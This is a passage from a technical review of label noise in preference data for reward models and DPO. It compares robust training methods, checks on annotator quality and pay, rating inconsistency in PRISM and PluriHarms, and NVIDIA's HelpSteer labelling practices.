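| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% | 67.6% |

Uniform random flips are the noise that robust DPO assumes, and robust DPO beat smoothing in all three tests, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. PORT, the team's own method, did better still. It weights each position in a pair of answers separately, with less weight where the policy gives the rejected answer's token an unusually high probability relative to the chosen answer's.

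### R³M: wrong labels as sparse outliers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a small number don't. Its method, R³M, adds a correction δ to each pair's score gap d, so the chance of the recorded label becomes σ(d + δ). An ℓ1 penalty, λ|δ|, keeps most corrections at zero.

Training alternates between two steps:

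1. Hold the reward model fixed and set each pair's correction to the larger of zero and log(1/λ − 1) − d.
2. Hold the corrections fixed and update the reward model.

This caps the gradient from any label at λ. With λ = 0.6, for example, a pair gets a correction once the reward model gives the recorded answer less than a 40% chance. If the model gives that answer a 10% chance, the correction is 1.79 and the gradient is 0.6, compared with 0.9 in ordinary training. With the random-answer term that Christiano and colleagues used, the gradient approaches zero as the reward model disagrees more strongly with the label. R³M's gradient stays at the cap, so a wrong label on a very clear pair still has as much influence as any label can.

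Because of this, errors on clear pairs should be hard for R³M to handle, and tests on simulated robots support this. In one test, the team flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences. With 6.25% of labels flipped, ordinary training produced policies for Ant, the four-legged robot, that earned 88% of the return available with the true reward, while R³M's policies earned 92%. With 25% flipped, both methods did poorly, earning 21% and 26%. R³M was usually better than ordinary training in the other tests too.

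Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward model's error becomes small as data accumulate if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate of 20% breaks this condition. The proof also sets the penalty at a level equivalent to λ = 1, where any correction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. Every estimated correction is then zero and R³M becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so the theorem can't explain why R³M would do better.

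The team also applied R³M to DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarisation comparisons without altering any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the answers to 800 prompts with those of the starting model:

| Method | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| Train, drop pairs with low gaps, train again | 55.1% | 62.6% |
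| R³M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

R³M's lead of just over 4 points on each dataset is encouraging but not conclusive, because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On summaries, R³M's policy also lost more comparisons than ordinary DPO's (about 11% against 9%) and tied fewer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not model wrong labels, gained 2 points on HH-RLHF, so some of R³M's gain could also come from less memorisation in general.

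R³M gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take these figures as a sign that both datasets contain some wrong labels and that the summaries may contain more. But a lower λ would flag more pairs. The higher share for summaries is also unexpected, since Anthropic's annotators, who labeled HH-RLHF, agreed with researchers less often than OpenAI's annotators, who labeled the summaries.

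### FA-DPO: a flip probability for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that an annotator first forms a judgment that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that something then flips the label with a probability that depends on the pair. The method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), minimises

−log[(1 − ε_i)p_i + ε_i(1 − p_i)]

where p_i is the policy's probability for recorded label i and ε_i is the estimated chance that the label was flipped. With the same ε for every pair, this would be the random-answer correction from the Atari work. Its average differs from the ordinary loss on clean labels, but it has the same minimum if the flip rates are right. A loss therefore doesn't need to be unbiased in Chowdhury and colleagues' sense to lead to the right policy.

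FA-DPO estimates the flip probabilities as follows:

1. Start training the policy, which tends to learn general patterns before it memorises individual labels.
2. Use the early policy's predictions to fit a logistic regression for ε_i on features such as the answers' lengths.
3. Alternate between updating the policy for a few dozen batches and updating the regression.

If the policy gives a recorded label a probability of 10%, ordinary DPO's gradient is 0.9. FA-DPO's is 0.21 when ε_i is 0.2 and zero when ε_i is 0.5. When ε_i is above 0.5, the gradient changes direction and trains the policy towards the opposite label.

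For the main experiments, the researchers flipped labels with a random logistic model of the pairs' features and trained Pythia 1B. One dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. The other was HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected answers are very different in kind. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policies with their starting model:

| Loss | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% | HH Golden, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
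|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% | 87.0% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Smoothed | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 88.4% | 62.3% | 49.1% |
| Robust | 65.6% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 88.7% | 82.9% | 78.6% |

On HH Golden with 40% added flips, FA-DPO still ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, while none of the other methods exceeded 62%. The win rates on UltraFeedback are harder to interpret, because ordinary DPO did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%.

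These flips were also unusually easy to learn. The researchers flipped a label only when the logistic model gave it a flip probability above 0.8. Two pairs with the same features were therefore either both flipped or both left alone, so FA-DPO only had to find the region where all the labels were reversed. Careless mistakes by real annotators are unlikely to follow such a consistent rule. The researchers gave FA-DPO just the length features, to imitate a mismatch with the real cause of the flips, but its estimates still followed the true flip probabilities closely (a correlation of 0.935).

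The features also can't represent a bias towards longer answers. They include the absolute difference in length but not which answer is longer, so FA-DPO gives a label the same flip probability whether the annotator chose the longer answer or the shorter one. If annotators often wrongly choose the longer answer, the policy will probably learn the same bias.

The method depends heavily on how it is initialized. On HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped, fitting the flip model first raised the win rate from 53% to 83% under one training schedule and from 77% to 83% under another. The proof that the flip model converges assumes that the policy already predicts true preferences correctly, which is the result the method is meant to produce.

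### Optimal transport: comparing labels with those of similar answers

Pan and colleagues assume that similar answers deserve similar scores, so a label that differs from those of similar answers is more likely to be wrong. Their method, SelectiveRM (May 2026), uses optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. SelectiveRM needs labels for single answers, such as "good" or "bad", so it can't directly use comparisons between answers.

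In each training step, SelectiveRM does the following:

1. Represent each answer as a list of numbers with a language model that stays fixed, so that similar answers lie close together.
2. Predict a score for every answer.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each label to each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two answers plus the loss from using that label with that prediction.
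4. Find the cheapest matching that uses only a set share κ of the labels, and train on the matched ones.

Suppose a reward model gives each of five nearly identical answers an 80% chance of being good, and four are labelled "good" and one "bad". Matching a "good" label adds a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and matching the "bad" one adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The matching with the lowest total loss leaves out the "bad" label when κ is 0.8 but has to include it when κ is 1.

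The team flipped labels in the training sets of three datasets and measured the squared error on unaltered test labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM did clearly better than ordinary training but only slightly better than the best alternative method. The gains were smaller for policies trained against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a Qwen2.5 7B policy's safety score was 0.727 with ordinary training, 0.740 with the best alternative and 0.745 with SelectiveRM.

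The method works best when κ is close to one minus the noise rate, but teams rarely know that rate. The experiments are a weak test of the risk that the method removes sincere minority views, because they used the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels in the Cleanlab audit and left out HH-RLHF and SHP. Pan and colleagues also note that optimal transport takes more computation than ordinary training, which could matter for very large online systems.

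Reducing the weight of suspect labels too early can do harm, whatever the method. Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for when lower weights reduce the gradient bias caused by flips. If flips are uniform, the flip rate must exceed the average probability that the policy gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 50% at the start of DPO, so the condition fails for any flip rate below 50%, and lower weights remove more good information than noise. The condition holds later, once the policy separates most pairs well and wrong labels account for more of the remaining gradient.

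### Why the flip rate is hard to identify

All these methods depend on how many labels are wrong, whether through ε, λ, κ or an estimate for each pair. The labels alone often can't settle this. In the earlier example with 20% flips, answer A won 74% of the recorded comparisons although 90% of people preferred it. A team that sees only the 74% could fit it with several flip rates:

| Assumed flip rate | True preference that would explain 74% | Score gap |
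|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | Impossible, since it would exceed 100% | No limit |

Every row but the last fits perfectly. Underestimating the flip rate by 10 points gives a gap that is too small, while overestimating it by 10 points makes robust DPO widen the gap without limit.

A model that ties scores to features shared by many pairs restricts the possibilities, but close pairs still reveal little. A steep preference curve with some flips looks much like a shallower curve without them:

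| Score gap on the shallower curve | A wins, no flips | A wins, curve 25% steeper and 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 89.5% |

Making the difference between the curves twice the standard error would take over 9,000 labels at a gap of 1, but only about 50 at a gap of 4. The evidence comes from clear pairs, where flips keep the majority from rising above 1 − ε, and these pairs become rarer as a policy improves. A majority that levels off at 90% could also mean that a tenth of people sincerely disagree even on clear pairs.

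Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory. In practice, they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If flips are uniform, this can work even with noisy held-out labels, because the policy that ranks the most pairs correctly is still expected to match the most labels. If annotators share a bias, however, cross-validation favours the value whose policy best reproduces that bias.

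Repeated labels help, but it matters who provides them. Compare two explanations for the 74%:

| | No flips, 26% sincerely prefer B | 20% flips, 10% sincerely prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people give the same label | 62% | 62% |
| One person gives the same label twice | 100% | 68% |

Asking more people would measure the 74% more precisely but wouldn't separate taste from error. Estimating the flip rate from their labels would require a further assumption, such as that each pair has one correct answer, which would make the rate 26%. Asking the same person twice does separate taste from error, as long as their preference is stable and they don't remember their first answer. People may waver on close calls, in which case the repeated labels would overstate the flip rate. Repeats also cost money that could buy labels on new pairs.

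### Real labels and artificial flips

The corrections look much better on artificial flips than on labels as collected. With 20% added flips on HH Golden, FA-DPO's win rate was 53 points above ordinary DPO's. Without added flips, it led by only 1.7 points on HH Golden and was level on UltraFeedback. Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets without added flips, by nearly 10 points on HH Golden.

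Researchers who inject label noise choose its form, and that choice can change how much a corrected loss improves results. Zhu and colleagues compared uniform flips with errors concentrated on close pairs, both at a 40% noise level on HH-RLHF. Dr. DPO led ordinary DPO by 8.4 points with uniform flips and 5.0 points with errors on close pairs. PORT's lead fell from 12.5 points to 9.0.

Nobody knows which unaltered labels are wrong, so a higher win rate could come from correcting errors, from less memorisation, or from a change in how far the policy moves from its starting model. Bukharin and colleagues found that Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that R³M had corrected. As with the GPT-4 check on HH-RLHF, though, people might also disagree about those pairs. The kind of relabelling proposed earlier for HH-RLHF would help settle this, especially if some of the original annotators took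 part.

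## Test questions, repeated items and pay as checks on annotators

Corrected losses need some idea of how often labels are wrong, and a team can get one by checking the people who produce them. Five checks are common, and each is blind to some kind of error:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Guessing and haste on clear pairs | Mistakes on close pairs, and shortcuts that give the right answer on the tests |
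| The same item twice to one person | Answers that change at random | Any rule the person applies every time, such as picking the longer answer |
| The same item to several people | One person's unusual choices | Biases that most annotators share |
| Expert review | Departures from the developers' standard | The expert's own biases |
| Time per item | Answers that come faster than anyone could read | Slow carelessness, and people who wait before clicking |

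Timing is the cheapest of these checks. The two necklace answers discussed earlier contain 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator who picks one after ten seconds has almost certainly not read both. But timing can't distinguish a careful reader from someone who leaves the window open for two minutes and then guesses.

None of the automatic checks reliably shows when an annotator has misunderstood an instruction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator can answer repeated items consistently while judging something different from the others. To detect these differences, a team has to ask annotators how they understand the criteria or compare how different groups answer.

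### What 20 test questions can show

Suppose a team gives each annotator 20 test questions and removes anyone who gets four or more wrong. If a person errs independently on each question at rate e, the chance of removal is

1 − Σ C(20, k) eᵏ (1 − e)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. Different rules give these chances of removal:

| Rule | Annotator with 10% error | With 25% error | Guessing (50%) |
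|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests, remove at 3 errors | 32% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 20 tests, remove at 4 errors | 13% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 20 tests, remove at 5 errors | 4% | 59% | 99.4% |
| 40 tests, remove at 7 errors | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Twenty test questions are enough to identify annotators who guess all the time, but they are much less reliable for telling a fairly careful annotator from a fairly careless one. A stricter pass mark mostly trades wrongly passing careless annotators for wrongly failing careful ones.

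If 5% of items are tests, an annotator must label 400 items to answer 20 test questions. An annotator with a 25% error rate will have mislabeled about 95 real items by then. Raising the share of tests to 20% reduces the total to 100 labels, but a fifth of the paid work then yields no new data. Putting all the tests at the start is even faster, but it only shows how people work at the start.

### Holding labels until the verdict

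In 2019, OpenAI often caught careless workers too late. A slower pipeline can avoid this by holding each person's labels until they have answered all 20 test questions. At 50 items an hour, that takes eight hours, so the average label waits about four. This wait does no harm in a weekly cycle with a frozen policy. In a run like OpenAI's, with about 30 hours of labelling, the policy could complete over a quarter of its training in eight hours.

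The gain in accuracy depends on who fails. Suppose four fifths of the annotators have a 10% error rate, the others are worse, and the team deletes all labels from anyone with four or more errors. By the earlier rule, N labels with flip rate ε are worth roughly N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones:

| | Other fifth err 25% of the time | Other fifth guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate if the team uses every label | 13% | 18% |
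| Flip rate after deletion | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Share of labels left | 74% | 69% |
| Clean labels' worth per 100 collected, all used | 55 | 41 |
| Clean labels' worth per 100 collected, after deletion | 45 | 44 |

When careless annotators get 25% of their labels wrong, deleting their work makes the dataset more accurate but less useful. Most of their labels are right, and the rule also discards the work of 13% of the careful annotators. Deletion helps slightly when the bad annotators are guessing. This may partly explain why Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing from excluding annotators with poorer agreement.

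These figures assume random errors. If the people who fail the tests take the same shortcut, deleting their labels removes a bias that more data wouldn't fix, and the wait is easier to justify. A team can also stop giving work to people who fail but keep their earlier labels, which improves later labels without delaying the early ones.

### Choosing the test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two criteria for test questions. The answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong answer indicates carelessness rather than a different opinion. The question should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't recognize the tests and be careful only on those.

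A reward model can help find candidate test questions by picking out the pairs for which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Experts can then check the selection. When one large public reward model was tested on six datasets, its predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched over 90% of the recorded labels in most of the datasets.

Near-certain questions have a drawback, which follows from one of the paper's own models of effort. Effort θ runs from 0 to 1. In one model, the annotator judges a share θ of the items properly and guesses on the rest. In the other, the annotator prefers answer A with probability σ(θ(r_A − r_B)), so low effort blurs every judgment. At half effort, the two models predict the following chances of picking the better answer:

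| Kind of pair | Full effort | Half the items guessed | Every judgment blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair, score gap 2 | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| Very clear pair, score gap 9.2 | 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

If carelessness makes judgment noisier, an annotator working at half effort fails only one in a hundred very clear test questions, while their ordinary labels get much worse. Somewhat harder test questions would detect this, but some careful annotators would also fail them because they disagree with the expected answer.

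The team tried very clear test questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers, two of which were tests, and chose the safer answer in each pair. For 45 people, the tests were ordinary-looking pairs with a predicted preference above 99.99%. For the other 45, the same pairs carried an instruction such as "please select Response 1". Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both tests right.

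| Type of test | Accuracy on other items, passed both tests | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking tests are better at identifying good annotators. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With seven other items per person, the 4.1-point advantage has a standard error of about 5 points, even if half of each group passed. The seven items were also fairly clear, so the experiment provides little evidence about close pairs. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

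### Repeats compared with expert review

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare expert review with asking annotators the same question twice. They use the model in which an annotator judges a share of the items properly, here called η, and flips a coin on the rest. An annotator with η = 0.8 gives random answers to 20% of the items.

An annotator with effort η agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη)/2. The factor c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p is the share of people who prefer answer A and p_e is the expert's chance of preferring it. On close pairs c is near zero, so effort hardly changes the agreement rate. The annotator agrees with their own earlier label with probability (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator changes their answer.

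For example, take pairs on which 70% of people prefer A, the expert has the same 70% chance of doing so, and δ is 0.02:

| Comparison | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Items needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the expert | 58% | 56.4% | about 3,800 |
| With the annotator's own earlier label | 99% | 89.2% | about 40 |

The last column is the number of items at which the difference reaches two standard errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that, on three real datasets with many close pairs, even an ideal test that knows the true preference probabilities needs about 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company with enough expert time for these inspections could have the experts do the labelling instead.

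Repeats look much better here because of the model's assumption that careful annotators rarely change their answers. Suppose a team uses 20 repeats and flags anyone who contradicts themselves at least twice. At the agreement rates in the table, this rule flags 2% of careful annotators and 65% of those who guess on a fifth of items. But if careful annotators change their answers on 10% of repeats, it flags 61% of them. Abercrombie and colleagues found 25% inconsistency on language tasks, which suggests that wrongly flagging careful annotators is a real risk.

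Repeating items costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Swapping the order of the two answers the second time also exposes anyone who always clicks the one on the left.

### Paying for passed checks

Both 2025 papers also analyze how a company should pay annotators when it can't observe their effort. The company offers a contract, and the annotator then chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the trouble of working carefully. The papers assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay and that each further improvement in care takes at least as much extra effort as the last. If annotators didn't mind uncertain pay, a single check could be enough.

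*How Humans Help LLMs* measures how far the company falls short of what it could gain if it saw effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks as follows once n is large:

| Contract | Payment | Shortfall is proportional to | With four times as many checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Base pay, plus a fixed amount for passing enough checks | 1/√(n log n) | Falls to a little under half |
| Linear | In proportion to the share of checks passed | 1/n | Falls to a quarter |

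No contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n, and under a bonus it shrinks more slowly because annotators adjust their effort. More checks make the test more precise, so someone a little above the pass mark can work slightly less hard and still expect the bonus. If effort stayed fixed, the chance of narrowly missing the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of checks, but this adjustment makes it fall much more slowly. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove the same rate for bonuses based on a broader class of effort estimates. They add that a bonus gives the company clearer control over minimum effort than linear pay does.

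The proofs assume that annotators who make less effort answer at random, but real annotators may follow a simple rule instead. Someone who always picks the longer answer will always match their own earlier labels, and so earns the maximum under a contract that rewards consistency. A team that pays for consistency therefore also needs test questions on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer, like those Scale AI added for OpenAI's descriptive-writing task.

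### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled preference that a label could record. They examined two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chat models' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They counted two scores from the same person as inconsistent if the prompts were similar but the scores differed by at least 15 points.

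Ratings were inconsistent in 19.9% of 683 rating pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. Both figures include differences that may be justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical answers. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that the team thought should affect the rating. For the three prompt pairs it judged equivalent, 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points.

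The clearest examples of annotators changing their scores are 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, answer and model were identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The PRISM team judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. The team selected these cases because the scores differed, so they don't measure how common such changes are. Scores also exaggerate the problem for preference labels, since someone who uses the scale differently from day to day may still pick the same answer in a comparison.

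To compare annotators in PluriHarms, the team sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate it. Most annotators averaged below 1. Their averages formed a continuous spread, with no separate group of bad annotators, so any cut-off would separate people who are nearly alike. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted the ratio. In the team's statistical model, differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the remaining variance, while differences between themes account for about half. Removing the worst annotators would therefore leave most of the inconsistency.

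### Whether filtering removes errors or viewpoints

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. But the 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators, who rated harm higher, and the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by half that, or 6.6 points.

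The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority, counting any rating above 50 as harmful. Drawing from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some verdicts on close prompts are likely to change whichever half a team drops, so a random half would be a useful comparison.

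The people removed are probably not simply careless, because an annotator who follows a clear rule can still have a high ratio. Suppose one annotator rates every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. Their ratings don't vary within a theme, so their ratio is zero. Another gives 90 to prompts that ask for usable instructions and 30 to the rest. If half the prompts in each theme ask for instructions, this annotator's ratio is about 1, the same as if they had rated at random. Filtering would remove them for judging case by case, even though they might give identical ratings a month later.

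The direction of the gap also counts against pure guessing. Random ratings average about 50, so guessing could lower the less consistent half's average towards 50 but not below it. The 14 PluriHarms prompts in the team's seven pairs have an average rating of about 55, so two equal halves 13.2 points apart would average about 62 and, for the less consistent half, 48. This is only suggestive, because those 14 prompts may not be typical and careless people may leave the slider low.

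A better test of whether the less consistent half of the annotators are guessing or are more permissive would compare both halves on plainly harmless prompts. Annotators who are guessing should rate those prompts as more harmful than the other half does, while more permissive annotators should rate them the same or lower. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency improves a reward model. Until someone tests that, a team that does so risks making its labels stricter about harm without making them more accurate.

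### Annotators who use AI

Some annotators use a chatbot to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had seen responses written by a language model. Others may have missed them or never looked. Of those 44, 28 noticed an AI-like style and 19 noticed overly fluent or generic text. Fourteen noticed close similarity between different workers' responses, 14 noticed leftover formatting marks, and nine heard about it from the workers themselves. Twenty-five excluded the responses, although signs like these are unreliable and acting on them can cost honest workers their pay.

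A preference label is a single click, so it has no writing style to examine. An annotator who submits a chatbot's choices would also pass most of the checks described above. The chatbot usually gets clear test questions right, particularly if another model selected them, and it tends to give the same answer when an item is repeated, and two annotators who use the same chatbot will agree with each other.

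*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for multiple-choice labels that doesn't require known correct answers. The team collecting the data has a language model label some of the same items, then measures whether two workers' answers are still correlated after accounting for the model's answers.

For example, suppose the chatbot picks answer A on 100 pairs. Two workers who copy it will agree on all 100, which gives no evidence that either read anything. If two other workers each overruled the chatbot on 20 of the pairs at random, they would overlap on about four. An overlap of 12 suggests that both were responding to something in the answers.

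Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that their scoring method works under certain conditions and report that it reliably detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets. For preference labels, it would probably have trouble with honest annotators who rarely disagree with the chatbot. It could also give a good score to two people who both choose the longer answer, because they would then overrule the chatbot on the same pairs.

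## Spending a labelling budget in HelpSteer and RLTHF

Even good annotators mislabel some pairs, so a team with a fixed budget has to decide which pairs should get more than one opinion. It can pay several people to judge every pair, or let an AI model label most of them and send people only the doubtful ones. NVIDIA used the first approach for its HelpSteer datasets, and Xu and colleagues proposed the second in RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback).

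### NVIDIA's three to five annotators

For the original HelpSteer, NVIDIA bought one set of ratings per answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) raised this to at least three in *HelpSteer2*. Each annotator scored an answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If the three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the item. Items averaged 3.41 annotators, so about a fifth needed the extra two.

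While rating the answers, the annotators also compared them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these comparisons, which use a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for a larger dataset that includes science, code and 13 languages besides English. Over 6,400 annotators worked on it. Those labelling science needed a relevant degree, and those labelling code needed software experience.

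| Dataset | Label | Annotators per item | Agreement after discarding | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Rating of each answer | 3, or 5 after strong disagreement | 0.791 (helpfulness) | 10,681 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparison | 3–5 | 0.878 | 7,118 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Comparison | 3–5 | 0.890 | 40,476, including ties |

The agreement scores are weighted kappas, which correct for chance and count large disagreements more than small ones.

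For the comparisons, NVIDIA kept the three most similar labels on each pair. It dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to a whole number. It excluded pairs that rounded to zero from reward-model training. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero.

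In HelpSteer2-Preference, the first rule removed 10% of the pairs and the second removed 22% of the rest, leaving about 70% of the original pairs. With an average of 3.41 annotators per item, each training pair therefore required nearly five labels. The ratings in HelpSteer2 required even more labelling, because NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, excluded about half of all annotations.

### Agreement after discarding the disagreements

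Agreement on HelpSteer2-Preference was only 0.489 before any filtering. Without any relabelling, keeping the three closest labels and dropping the widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and then dropping the ties raised it to 0.878.

The method would produce some of that increase even if the annotators labelled at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would give perfect agreement on pure noise. The effect is less extreme on NVIDIA's finer scale, but the final scores are still weak evidence of how reliable the annotators were. The filter can also hide real disagreement. Labels of −3, −3, 1, 1 and 2 become a slight preference for the second answer, although two of the five annotators thought the first was much better.

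HelpSteer2's increase in annotator agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection is better evidence, because it came partly from clearer guidelines, at least two human reviews of each annotation, and the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others. However, the 0.706 figure covers only the three closest ratings.

### Whether the extra labels made better reward models

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on each dataset and got 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 has repeated labels, but it also has different prompts, answers from several stronger models, and stricter review, all of which could have contributed to the gain. Nearly four fifths of the gain came from the safety and reasoning categories, which HelpSteer2 doesn't specifically target, and the model trained on HelpSteer's single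 ratings was 2 points better on ordinary chat. HelpSteer's prompts were all business tasks such as summarising a document, which may explain more of the gap than the number of annotators does.

An ablation on HelpSteer2-Preference holds the prompts and answers fixed. Training on the filtered data gave a RewardBench score of 93.7%. Restoring the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the score to 92.7%, and then using every label, instead of the three closest to each other, lowered it to 92.3%. Most of the drop was on Chat-Hard, which compares good answers with slightly better ones. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and checkpoint for each version by RewardBench score, so chance could have contributed.

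In OpenAI's summarisation project, by contrast, keeping the low-confidence labels made the reward models more accurate. The two results needn't conflict. A label that one annotator gave with little confidence can still be right more often than not, whereas NVIDIA removed pairs on which several people had disagreed about which response was better.

Repetition also can't remove a bias that annotators share. HelpSteer3-Preference's English subsets have agreement scores of 0.894 to 0.897, against 0.857 for the multilingual subset. Yet the reward model trained on the English subsets was far more easily swayed by length. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model scored a short correct answer above a wrong one:

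| Training data | Wrong answer is also short | Wrong answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| English subsets | 84.6% | 59.8% |
| Multilingual subset | 84.7% | 78.3% |

Different vendors supplied the two groups of annotators, and the prompts and answers differed too, so it's hard to say what caused the difference. The higher agreement in English did not prevent it.

A larger dataset alone didn't help much either. On two newer tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a reward model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The same base model scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has less than a quarter as many pairs. The best results came from training on only the English pairs or only the multilingual pairs.

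### One label on three pairs, or three labels on one

A simplified calculation shows when it is worth labelling the same pair more than once. It assumes that each pair has one right answer and that raters err independently 25% of the time. By the earlier rule, a label with error rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a perfect label, so a single label here is worth about 0.25 of a perfect one.

A majority of three is wrong when two or three raters err:

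3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

That makes it worth (1 − 0.3125)² = 0.47. Its labels cost three times as much but give less than twice the value, so single labels are better value if new pairs are free. But someone has to find or write each prompt and generate the answers. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, the value per unit of money is 0.25/(1 + c) for single labels and 0.47/(3 + c) for triple labels. These are equal when c is about 1.25.

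| Cost of preparing a pair, in labels | One label each | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| 1.25 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

*Perfect labels' worth per 100 label prices spent*

Most of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and language models wrote nearly all the answers. Both are cheap to obtain, so by this calculation NVIDIA would have done better to label each item once. Labelling the same item several times is better when a specialist has to write each problem, or when an answer takes hours of computing.

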